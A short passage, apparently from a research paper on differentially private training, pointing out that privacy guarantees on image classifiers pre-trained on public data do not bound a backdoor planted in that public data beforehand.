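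Many other private models are pre-trained on public data. Xie and colleagues, for example, started their CIFAR-10 experiments from a network trained without differential privacy on CIFAR-100. The guarantee covers only the later private training, so it does not limit a backdoor planted in the public data beforehand. Private fine-tuning might weaken such a backdoor, but the owner cannot tell from the value of ε whether it has.
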